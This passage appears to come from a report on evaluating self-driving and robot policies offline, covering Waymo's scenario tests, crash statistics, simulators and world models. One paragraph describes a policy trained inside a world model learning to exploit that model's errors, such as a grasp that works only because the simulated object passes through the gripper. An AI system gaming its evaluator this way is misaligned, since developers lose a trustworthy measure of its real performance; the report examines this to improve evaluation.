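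The scenarios carry no weights for how often they occur on the road, and Kusano and colleagues do not try to predict a number of crashes. But requiring the car to do well in every group is a good answer to the premise about frequency. Let q(s) be the reference driver's crash share in encounters of type s. If p(s) ≤ q(s) for every type, then

$$\sum_s \lambda(s)\,p(s) \le \sum_s \lambda(s)\,q(s)$$

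whatever the frequencies are. The car is at least as safe as the reference driver even if nobody knows how often each encounter happens.

This reasoning assumes that both drivers get into the same encounters, that the list of types is complete, that the test results hold on the road and that the groups are narrow enough. One of Waymo's groups combines left turns, right turns and straight crossings by other vehicles. A car could beat the reference driver in the group as a whole but do worse in the most common of the three on the road.

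Waymo used road tests with a safety driver to check whether its scenario library was complete. It simulated what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and found 419 simulated collisions in which the car was responding to someone else's move. The library had no match for 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of these, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the library did not include. Kusano and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that the library already covered most events, but Waymo had still missed a quarter of the events found in one period of road testing, despite systematic planning, crash databases and years of earlier driving. Waymo added scenarios to match them, so its library does not depend on imagination alone. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) also lists public-road logs as a source of scenarios.

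Waymo also repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software, to check that the simulator does not produce fewer collisions than the track. These runs use soft pedestrian and cyclist mannequins because the car has to keep going even if it is about to hit something. The runs cannot show whether the car would treat a person the same way as a mannequin.

The programme deliberately leaves out some kinds of crash. It does not seek out encounters that the reference driver would easily survive, since they do little to separate good drivers from bad ones, and it uses other methods to find unusual failures in them. Its collision count also excludes impacts to the rear two-thirds of the car and impacts while the car is stationary. On the road, front-to-rear crashes are the most common kind of injury crash, making up 88 of the roughly 180 in Waymo's driverless record through June 2026. These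 figures do not separate the cases in which another vehicle ran into the Waymo car, but Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which reviews 78 of the company's more serious crashes, notes that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

Waymo's later record in San Francisco does not show how accurate the staged tests were. Its cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, which is consistent with their having passed the tests. But the tests produced no numerical prediction to compare with that figure, and Waymo also used several other methods to decide that the car was ready.

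### What staging can establish

Some results from a track do carry over to the road. A car travelling at 40 mph needs 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry surface. If it starts to brake 15 metres from an obstacle, it will hit it at about 20 mph, whether the obstacle is a dummy or a person and whether or not the event was rehearsed. The damage an impact does to a car body at a given speed and angle also carries over. If a car fails a staged test because it brakes too late to stop in the available distance, that is strong evidence that it would fail on the road. A staged success is weaker evidence, because on the road the car also has to recognise what is in front of it.

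Tests can also use real crashes instead of imagined situations. Investigators reconstruct the crashes that happened in one area, and testers put the candidate in the place of one of the drivers. They weight each result by how often that kind of crash occurred per mile, which supplies a measured λ. Waymo cites a reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its simulated car avoided 82% of the collisions when it had to respond to another driver's action.

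But reconstructed crashes are not a fair sample, because they leave out the encounters that human drivers handled safely. Suppose that drivers meet some hazard 1,000 times per 100 million miles and crash 10 times, and that a candidate policy would avoid 8 of those crashes but crash in 20 of the 990 encounters that people handled safely. Tests on the reconstructed crashes would show 80% fewer crashes, although the true number would rise from 10 to 22.

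A staged crash cannot give a policy's value by itself, but it can contribute to an estimate if someone separately measures how often the staged situation occurs on the road and sets a credible limit on the difference between track and road.

Staged encounters can narrow the range of possible values for candidate B, which takes the hard shoulder in a fifth of its encounters with stopped cars. From the log alone, B's value could be anywhere between 0.792 and 0.992, because no driver had used the shoulder. Suppose that 97 of 100 staged shoulder manoeuvres end safely, and that engineers assume the real share is within 0.1 of this. Ignoring sampling error, B's value is then between about 0.966 and 0.992. This range is about an eighth as wide, but it still includes the drivers' own value of 0.989, and it depends entirely on the assumed limit of 0.1. The engineers could also stage some braking encounters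 and compare the results with the 990 in the log, but a close match for braking would not guarantee one for the shoulder.

### Crash reports and near misses

Reports of real crashes avoid the problems of dummies and scripts, but they have the opposite gap from ordinary driving logs. They describe manoeuvres that failed and leave out the times when the same manoeuvres succeeded.

Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Negative Data*, tried combining the two kinds of record. They showed GPT-4o, a model that handles both images and text, a driving scene and a possible action, and asked whether the action was unsafe, safe but not what a reasonable driver would choose, or reasonable. In some versions of the test, a program first retrieved similar scenes from ordinary driving, or from ordinary driving and about 1,400 US crash reports. The researchers compared the answers with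 human judgements of 1,275 combinations of scene and action:

| Records available to the model | Reasonable actions recognised | Unsafe actions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 72% |
| Ordinary driving | 27% | 68% |
| Ordinary driving and crash reports | 53% | 50% |

With the crash reports, the model correctly identified about twice as many reasonable actions. Records of ordinary driving alone hardly helped, so the improvement came mainly from examples of failure. But the model also missed half of the unsafe actions, compared with 28% when it had no records. Patrikar and colleagues suggest that the model treated the absence of a similar crash as evidence that an action was safe. They expect a larger collection of reports to reduce the problem. In another version, the model also considered alternative actions before answering, and the share of unsafe actions it misclassified as reasonable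 fell from 36% to 24%.

The human judges saw only an image and a description of each scene, and nobody carried out the actions. The experiment therefore measures how closely the model agrees with the judges' opinions about safety. Crash reports brought the model closer to their opinions about assertive driving, but the study does not estimate how often any manoeuvre leads to a crash.

Estimating that requires knowing how much driving produced the reports. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) counts Waymo vehicles in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026, up to November 19. Without mileage, this could mean that Waymo's cars are unusually dangerous or that they do most of the driverless driving. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that US companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo reports its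 driverless mileage voluntarily.

Even with the mileage, the institute had to make the reports comparable with police records, because companies reported minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not. It judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of 736 crashes to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, over about 50 million miles. Waymo later reported a similar reduction in injury crashes, 82%.

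Near-crash records include narrow escapes as well as failures, and they can contain much more detail. Kusano and colleagues note that police reports and later investigations contain little information about how vehicles moved before impact, so they also use dashcam recordings and studies in which instrumented cars recorded volunteers' everyday driving. These recordings can show whether swerving or braking helped a driver avoid a crash. But the number of near-crashes depends partly on how they are defined. If hard braking is the criterion, Waymo's more cautious software version would have produced more near-crashes than the version that passed close to the pedestrian.

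Outside researchers see few of the detailed records that companies hold. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of autonomous-driving companies who work with crash and near-crash data. The employees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Preparing the data takes a lot of work, and the prepared data can reveal how a company builds and improves its models, so sharing it is contentious even between teams in the same company. Official forms do not supply these records either. According to Sandhaus and colleagues, even the most comprehensive public collections of autonomous-vehicle crashes lack the exact time, the speed at impact and detailed records of movement.

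They conclude that a lack of incentive keeps companies from sharing data more than a lack of tools does. They propose, among other things, a common virtual platform for crash-prone road situations, where companies could pool their knowledge of hazards without exposing their own software. This could make test libraries more complete, but estimating a crash rate would also require companies to share how often each situation occurred.

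### Random variation in normal driving

A company that runs its own fleet can improve the log by varying the cars' choices at random when more than one choice is acceptable. Suppose a fleet comes up behind double-parked vans 10,000 times a month, and engineers consider both waiting and passing at walking pace safe. The software waits with probability 0.9 and passes with probability 0.1, and records both probabilities and its choice.

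The log then contains about 1,000 passes that were chosen at random, so no hidden feature of the street can explain why the car passed. For a candidate that always passes, each of these records has a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 0, so the effective sample size is about 1,000. That is enough to measure a 3% rate of hard braking to within about one percentage point. The street, the van and the other drivers are real, and the log also shows how often the situation occurs.

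The method is impractical for rare crashes. By the rule of three, the fleet would need three million passes without a crash to show that the crash rate is below one in a million, which would take 250 years at 1,000 passes a month. The method also works best when the outcome follows soon after a single random choice. If the evaluator wanted the value of a whole trip with five such choices, the weights would multiply to 100,000.

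Engineers also randomise only among choices they already accept. If a safety check blocks passing whenever the opposite lane is occupied, the log will contain no passes in that situation. Randomisation is therefore most useful for comparing policies that differ modestly in everyday situations, where it provides better evidence than a test track could.

### Gradual deployment and the number of miles

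The remaining way to get data on a new policy is to run it, first under easy conditions and then under harder ones. Waymo, for example, starts driverless service in a limited area and expands it as evidence accumulates. Within each stage, the log records what the policy itself did, so evaluators can judge its performance so far without reweighting old decisions or guessing at missing outcomes. However, any failures happen among the public.

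Evidence from one stage of a rollout also covers the next stage imperfectly. Waymo began in the suburbs around Chandler. When it prepared to expand, Kusano and colleagues found eight to nine times as many pedestrians in San Francisco and central Phoenix as in those suburbs. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler. A long safe record in the suburbs would have included few such scenes.

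*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. It concluded that test driving alone could not provide this evidence before release, since existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. The most that any developer had logged was about 1.3 million miles, according to Fortune (2016).

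Measuring a fleet's death rate takes many miles because road deaths are rare. Fortune reports 32,028 US road deaths in 2013 and about 3 trillion miles driven a year, which is 1.07 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 280 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than this. If its true rate were only 20% lower, it would need on the order of five billion miles to show the difference.

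By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 280 million required if no one had died. But at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of one, fell, and was hit by another vehicle. One death raises the required distance to about 440 million miles, whoever was at fault. The national rate is only a rough standard here, because it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes.

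The evidence is much stronger for injuries. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human figure is adjusted for crashes not reported to the police, but airbag deployments, compared without that adjustment, are also 82% lower. At these rates, 10 million miles would produce about 7 injury crashes instead of 38. Paddock's 2016 claim that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety is right for deaths, but not for a difference in injuries this large.

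Waymo collected these miles after release, while carrying passengers, so its record is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release. The record also combines many versions of the software. An evaluator judging next month's version must rely on logs from earlier versions, which is the usual problem of offline evaluation, though with much better data than most evaluators have. Separating the versions would leave fewer miles for each and make comparisons less precise.

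The 82% applies only to surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few miles on freeways to include them in the comparison. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone on November 5, 2026, and that the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling their repeated entry into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere.

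Waymo knew about this kind of problem before the failure, and had paused its freeway service in May to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Any tests it ran before resuming did not ensure that the cars would stay out of closed lanes. Staging is also most difficult on freeways. In discussing heavy trucks, Kusano and colleagues note that the movable dummy vehicles used on tracks have a limited top speed, so a highway programme may have to rely more on fully simulated encounters.

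Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. According to AutoSpies, the recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none with a collision. If we treat the eleven as independent, they are compatible with a collision in up to 24% of such incidents. Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. These tests will produce more records of closed lanes, though the specialists' interventions will cut some of them short.

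## What simulated outcomes can and cannot replace

In a simulator, candidate B can take the hard shoulder a million times without hurting anyone, and testers can repeat the same encounter with a different manoeuvre each time. This isn't possible on a real road or with a log. But a simulated outcome comes from assumptions about cars, roads and drivers, or from a model fitted to recordings, and it can replace a missing outcome only where those assumptions or that model are right.

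### Where simulated outcomes come from

Driving simulators differ mainly in how they produce what the policy sees and in how they move the other road users:

| Kind of simulator | What the policy sees | What the other road users do |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built physics (CARLA) | Computer graphics | Follow programmed rules |
| Log replay (NAVSIM) | The original recording | Repeat their recorded movements |
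| Reactive traffic (CtRL-Sim) | Positions on a map | React, as a model of recorded drivers predicts |
| Rebuilt scenes (AlpaSim) | Images of a reconstructed scene from the car's new position | Often repeat their recorded movements |
| Learned world model | Images generated from earlier images and the action | Whatever the model generates |

The driving simulator CARLA responds to the policy at every step and renders the resulting camera images (*Comfortably Stuck*, 2026). Rule-based programs drive its other cars, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026). Such a simulator gives an outcome for any manoeuvre, but that outcome always follows from the physics and traffic rules its programmers wrote.

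In NAVSIM, the policy uses a recorded moment to plan a path for the next few seconds. *TerraTransfer* (2026) points out that such tests score the plan rather than the path the car would actually drive. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, describes NAVSIM as close to closed-loop testing, while *Lao Siji* (2026), which presents a driving policy, treats it as an open-loop test. The second description seems more accurate, because the policy never responds to the consequences of its plan.

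Simulated traffic that only replays recorded movements can make a driving policy look worse or better than it is. If the policy brakes where the recorded car kept going, the car behind runs into it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. If the policy pulls into a gap, the gap stays open even if a real driver behind would have closed it.

*CtRL-Sim* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated drivers on Waymo's public recordings so that they react to the car under test. Over eight-second scenes, these drivers had a collision rate of 5.8%, compared with 2.8% when the researchers replayed the recorded actions through the same physics. Reactive traffic is therefore not necessarily realistic, and its realism is hard to check. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) compares its simulated drivers with 1,715 recorded ones on measures such as acceleration and time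 to collision. This comparison shows whether the simulated drivers behave like drivers who met the logged car, but not whether they would respond realistically to a manoeuvre that the logged car never made.

According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), AlpaSim reconstructs a recorded scene in three dimensions and renders new camera images from wherever the policy has taken the car. However, the other road users may not react to the car. On the AlpaSim track that *Lao Siji* used, they repeated their recorded movements. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports a similar limit in its own tests of interaction.

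A reconstruction is also most reliable near the cameras' path. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) treats rebuilt scenes as a strong reference for real driving because its test drives stay close to the recorded path. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) generates new drives in rebuilt scenes and filters them by distance, among other criteria, to keep the data realistic. The images are therefore less reliable for a candidate that departs far from past driving.

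### The simulation lemma

A standard result, the *simulation lemma*, relates a simulator's errors to the error in a policy's estimated value. For a situation s and action a, let ε(s,a) be the largest gap between the simulator's probability and the true probability of anything that could happen next. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the simulated value V̂ satisfies

$$\left|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)\right| \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

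where the average is over real runs of the candidate. To see why, picture a real run and a simulated run that start in the same situation and stay together as far as the probabilities allow. At each decision they part with probability ε(s,a). If they never part, they earn the same reward, and if they do, their rewards differ by at most 1. The error in the value is therefore no larger than the chance that they part, which is at most the sum of the chances at each decision.

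The simulator's errors add up across decisions instead of multiplying as importance weights do, so an error of 0.001 at each of 20 decisions changes the value by at most 0.02. The simulator also needs to be accurate only in situations the candidate policy encounters, so one with a poor model of snow can still be used to evaluate a car that drives only in dry weather.

A model fitted to a log is usually accurate for situations and actions other than those a candidate policy would produce. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (Deb, Wright and Banerjee, 2026) fits its model in the usual way, by minimising average prediction error over the logged steps. The paper correctly notes that what follows an action depends on the situation and the action, whichever policy is running. This is why one model can be used for many candidates. But the fitted model's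 accuracy depends on which situations and actions the behaviour policy recorded.

In the stopped-car example, suppose a fitted simulator has a gap of 0.001 for braking and 0.1 for swerving. Because 99% of the log is braking, a test on held-out records would find an average gap of about 0.002. For candidate A, which swerves half the time, the average is 0.05, or 25 times as large. For candidate B, it is 0.0008 plus a fifth of the gap for the hard shoulder, which could be anything up to 1. In general, a candidate's average gap is at most the largest density ratio times the log's average, which gives a limit of 0.1 for A and no limit for B. The simulator produces a figure for both candidates, but it does not remove the coverage problem.

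### Going beyond the log

A simulator can draw on more than the log. The formula for stopping distance holds at speeds that no logged driver reached. A video model trained on a large part of the internet probably had footage of cars on hard shoulders in its training data, even if the fleet's log contains none. The argument from two worlds with the same log concerned what can be determined from the log alone, so physics or other recordings could in principle distinguish the two worlds.

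How well the reply holds up depends on the question. Researchers can use physics to predict where a car will stop, but not whether the driver behind will make room for it. To show that a model has learned something that holds beyond its training data, they would have to use it to predict the results of actions or scenes absent from that data, then test the predictions by carrying out those actions or setting up those scenes. The candidate policies should differ from the policy that supplied the data, and some of the changes should be large enough to turn success into failure. Good predictions on held-out records from the same source would not be enough, as the simulator with the average gap of 0.002 illustrates.

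The BranchDrive data set could support a test of this kind inside a simulator, since it contains the outcomes of thirteen manoeuvres at each of 606 decision points in CARLA. Because Khanzada and colleagues could not save and restore CARLA's complete state, they drove each route again from the start with the same settings and random seed, then discarded cases in which the drives had diverged before the manoeuvre. They call the results matched runs and do not claim that these are exact counterfactuals. Only 606 of 2,467 groups of runs passed all the checks. Most of the others failed because they were incomplete or the car had not followed the intended commands.

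The prediction models were trained on 431 decision points and tested on 87 others. A model given both the recent driving history and the proposed manoeuvre predicted the car's path with an average error of 2.2 metres, compared with 4.9 metres for a model given only the manoeuvre and 4.2 metres for one given only the history. On a score that combined distance from others, progress and comfort, choosing the manoeuvre with the best predicted result achieved 46% of the possible improvement over always following the expert.

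The chosen manoeuvres also brought the car an average of 3 centimetres closer to other road users, which failed a criterion the researchers had set in advance. They then required a safety margin of 7.5 metres to allow for the model's past errors, which ruled out every alternative to the expert. As with candidate B, the cautious rule prevented bad choices but did not help to evaluate the untried ones.

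Khanzada and colleagues list several limits. Each manoeuvre lasts 2.5 seconds before the expert takes over again, the decision points come from two simulated towns and nine types of scenario, and the study does not validate labels for collisions. They make no claim about safety on real roads. Another limit is that the models saw all thirteen manoeuvres during training, so the results show how well they generalise to new places but not to new actions. A more relevant test for offline evaluation would be to leave every manoeuvre that steers right out of the training data and then predict the outcomes of those manoeuvres.

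### World models and real robots

Most evidence from real trials comes from robot arms. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind study, adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a robot's four cameras would show after given arm movements. The policy chooses its next movements from the generated images, and the loop continues for eight seconds. People then judge from the video whether the robot completed the task. Across eight policies and five tasks, the simulated success rates ranked the policies accurately but were lower than those in real trials.

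The researchers also tested scenes unlike the training data. They used an image editor to change the background, add soft toys or replace the target object with an unfamiliar one, and then built the same scenes for the real robot. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would harm performance most and the toys least, and predicted and actual success had a correlation of 0.86. This is the kind of evidence needed to support the reply. The whole study drew on more than 1,600 real trials. However, it did not show that the model could accurately estimate success rates in new scenes, because its estimates were again too low.

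*PlayWorld* (2026) provides evidence that a world model can help evaluate policies that did not generate its training data. Its model learned from recordings of one policy playing with objects, yet its predictions correlated at 0.88 with real success across policies with different designs, training data and abilities. A play policy may produce unusually broad data, so the result does not show that a log of one skilled routine would work as well.

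Other studies report similar or higher correlations. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilt the robot's surroundings in simulation and found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, though simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports 0.87 after fine-tuning, and notes that world models tended to underestimate policies before fine-tuning. But *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it tested made tasks easier than they really were, though it had only five real runs per policy and task. Because the direction of the bias varies, an evaluator cannot correct for it without some real trials.

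*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 across six policies, each with 90 real sessions. Its model received the starting image and the policy's sequence of actions, so the policy did not have to react to generated images. If the actions came from the real sessions, they contained clues about the outcome. For example, a robot that reaches for a cup a second time probably missed it the first time.

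There is much less evidence for full-sized cars. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compared six versions of a driving policy in a world model and in real-vehicle tests, and reports that the rankings matched for hazardous lane changes and late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, which fits matching rankings only if one measure rises and the other falls as driving gets worse. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* found that four types of driving policy ranked in the same order when generated scenes replaced reconstructed ones, but this compares two simulators.

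### What a high correlation leaves out

Correlations across only six policies are imprecise. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.88 is about 0.24 to 0.99, and for 0.983 it is about 0.85 to 0.998.

The correlation also depends on how different the policies are. Suppose a world model's estimates have a typical random error of 7 percentage points. With six policies whose true success rates are spread evenly from 10% to 90%, the correlation would be about 0.97. If the rates ran from 45% to 55%, it would be about 0.44 with the same errors. Developers who want to know whether this week's version is better than last week's are usually comparing policies with similar success rates. A model can also have a correlation of 1 while shrinking every difference between policies to a fifth of its true size.

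Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested whether world models also reproduce the way policies fail. They ran five robot policies on 20 two-armed tasks in a conventional simulator, which served as the reference, and then in seven world models. To see how much of the disagreement was chance, they also ran the conventional simulator a second time. The average correlations across policies were these:

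| What they compared | Simulator run twice | Best world model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Share that fail through bad planning | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Share that fail through bad execution | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Share that fail at each stage of the task | 0.90 | 0.10 |

In one task, a policy usually failed while grasping the smallest block, but in one of the world models it mostly failed later, while placing a block. A developer who relied on that model would try to improve placing when the main problem was grasping.

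Zhang and colleagues then looked for small changes of scene that made a large difference in the reference simulator. When they turned a bottle by a further 20 degrees, one policy's success fell from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95% of the predictions understated the size of the change. The researchers had picked the pairs for their large differences, so this figure does not describe ordinary changes of scene. But large changes like these matter most to someone deciding where a robot can safely work. The prediction models for BranchDrive also understated differences, though less severely. The spread they predicted between manoeuvres was typically about 65% of the observed spread.

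Contact with objects is a common source of error. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their model could closely imitate a robot arm's movements but had difficulty generating realistic interaction with objects. In *RoboWorld* (2026), scenes were usually stable until the robot touched an object, which might then fall apart or change shape. The Veo model once produced an extra object while the gripper was handling another. Visual realism does not prevent such errors. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, studied seven world models and 324,000 short simulated segments from entries to a public competition. They concluded that responding faithfully to actions over a long run matters more than producing realistic images.

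Scoring the videos adds further error. *RoboWorld* scores success from the generated video with a program, which tended to give higher marks than people did.

These problems are more serious if developers train a policy inside the world model that will later evaluate it. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, warns that such a policy can exploit the model's errors, for example by learning a grasp that works only because the simulated object passes through the gripper. A model that ranks ordinary policies correctly may therefore fail on one that learned to exploit its errors over thousands of attempts. Offline training favours overestimated actions by the same process, and in both cases the remedy is to run the policy somewhere else.

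### Crashes that did not happen

Simulated outcomes would be most valuable for crashes, because logs contain so few. In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that crash prediction must draw on events that did not happen, because estimates based on crashes alone are too sensitive to chance. They propose generating variations of real scenes and adding near misses to the training data whenever a model's estimated probability of a crash exceeds some threshold.

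The argument about scarcity is sound, but the added examples depend on the model that selects them. If that model underestimates the risk of some kind of encounter, those encounters will fall below the threshold and stay out of the data. Li, Cao and colleagues say that common measures of near misses, such as time to collision, are good for ranking encounters by severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk.

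Present simulators produce too few of the worst crashes because most of them vary conditions such as grip, visibility and reaction time independently, whereas real hazards tend to coincide. Suppose that 1% of encounters happen on a slippery road and 1% in poor visibility. If the two are independent, they coincide in one encounter in 10,000. If half of the slippery encounters also have poor visibility, because rain causes both, they coincide in one in 200. A simulator that treats them as independent would then make the combination 50 times too rare, even if it matched the real frequency of each condition.

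In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) used simulated crashes to help train a driving policy. They ran imperfect policies in scenes rebuilt from the nuScenes data set and recorded what happened, including collisions and departures from the road. They then trained a new policy on this fixed log, with penalties for both. In 20 scenes with a sudden hazard, the new policy collided in 30% of runs, compared with 38% for the safest policy trained only by imitation.

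More varied data did not always help. When half of the generated data came from a policy that acted at random, the trained policy completed more of its routes in ordinary scenes but collided in 75% of the runs that included a sudden hazard. Noguchi and Yamamoto suggest that driving straight on looks good by comparison when most of the recorded alternatives are absurd. The collision rate was 87% without a term that kept the policy close to expert driving. Training on a fixed log can still favour actions that the log does not cover, even when the log comes from a simulator.

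The policies were trained and tested only in simulation. The policy that collided in 30% of the runs with a sudden hazard also collided in 51% of the ordinary scenes, far more often than any car on the road, so the results are useful for comparing training methods but not for predicting a crash rate. Part of the improvement may also reflect peculiarities of the simulator, which supplied both the training data and the test.

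### Making rare hazards common

Even with a perfect simulator, estimating a small crash rate by simulating ordinary driving would take an enormous number of runs. *Rare-event sampling* avoids this by making hazards frequent in the simulation and correcting for it afterwards. If a hazard of type s has probability λ(s) in real encounters and g(s) in the simulation, the estimate from n simulated encounters is

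$$\hat p_{\text{crash}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda(s_i)}{g(s_i)}\,c_i$$

where c is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The ratio is an importance weight, but here it corrects the frequency of situations instead of actions.

If a hazard arises in one encounter in 100,000, and a candidate policy crashes in a tenth of those encounters and in no others, its crash rate is one in a million. Ordinary simulation would need 100 million encounters to produce about 100 crashes, which gives a typical error of about 10%. If the tester puts the hazard into half of the simulated encounters, 2,000 are enough. Each crash is then weighted by the hazard's actual frequency divided by its simulated frequency, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. With 100 crashes, the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.00002/2,000, or one in a million.

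The saving is real, but the estimated crash rate is proportional to λ, the frequency of the hazard, which the simulation does not supply. As with staged crashes, an ordinary log can often supply it, and if the hazard is too rare to appear in the log, the log still gives an upper limit. If the log contains 100,000 encounters without the hazard, the rule of three puts λ below about 3 in 100,000, and the crash rate in this example below about 3 in a million. The limit on the crash rate also depends on the simulator being right that a tenth of hazard cases end in a crash.

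CtRL-Sim makes collisions more common in another way, by changing how the other drivers behave. Its model predicts the probability that a simulated driver will earn each amount G of future reward, and Rowe and colleagues multiply that probability by exp(κG). A negative κ makes low rewards, and hence collisions, more likely. To estimate a crash rate, an evaluator would have to undo this change and rely on the model's unmodified driving, in which collisions were already about twice as common as in the replayed recordings.

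Someone who only wants to find failures does not need λ. The Google DeepMind researchers used their Veo model to search for unsafe behaviour in edited scenes. A simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it followed an instruction to close a laptop with scissors still inside. The researchers then set up both scenes with real props, and the real robot did the same things.
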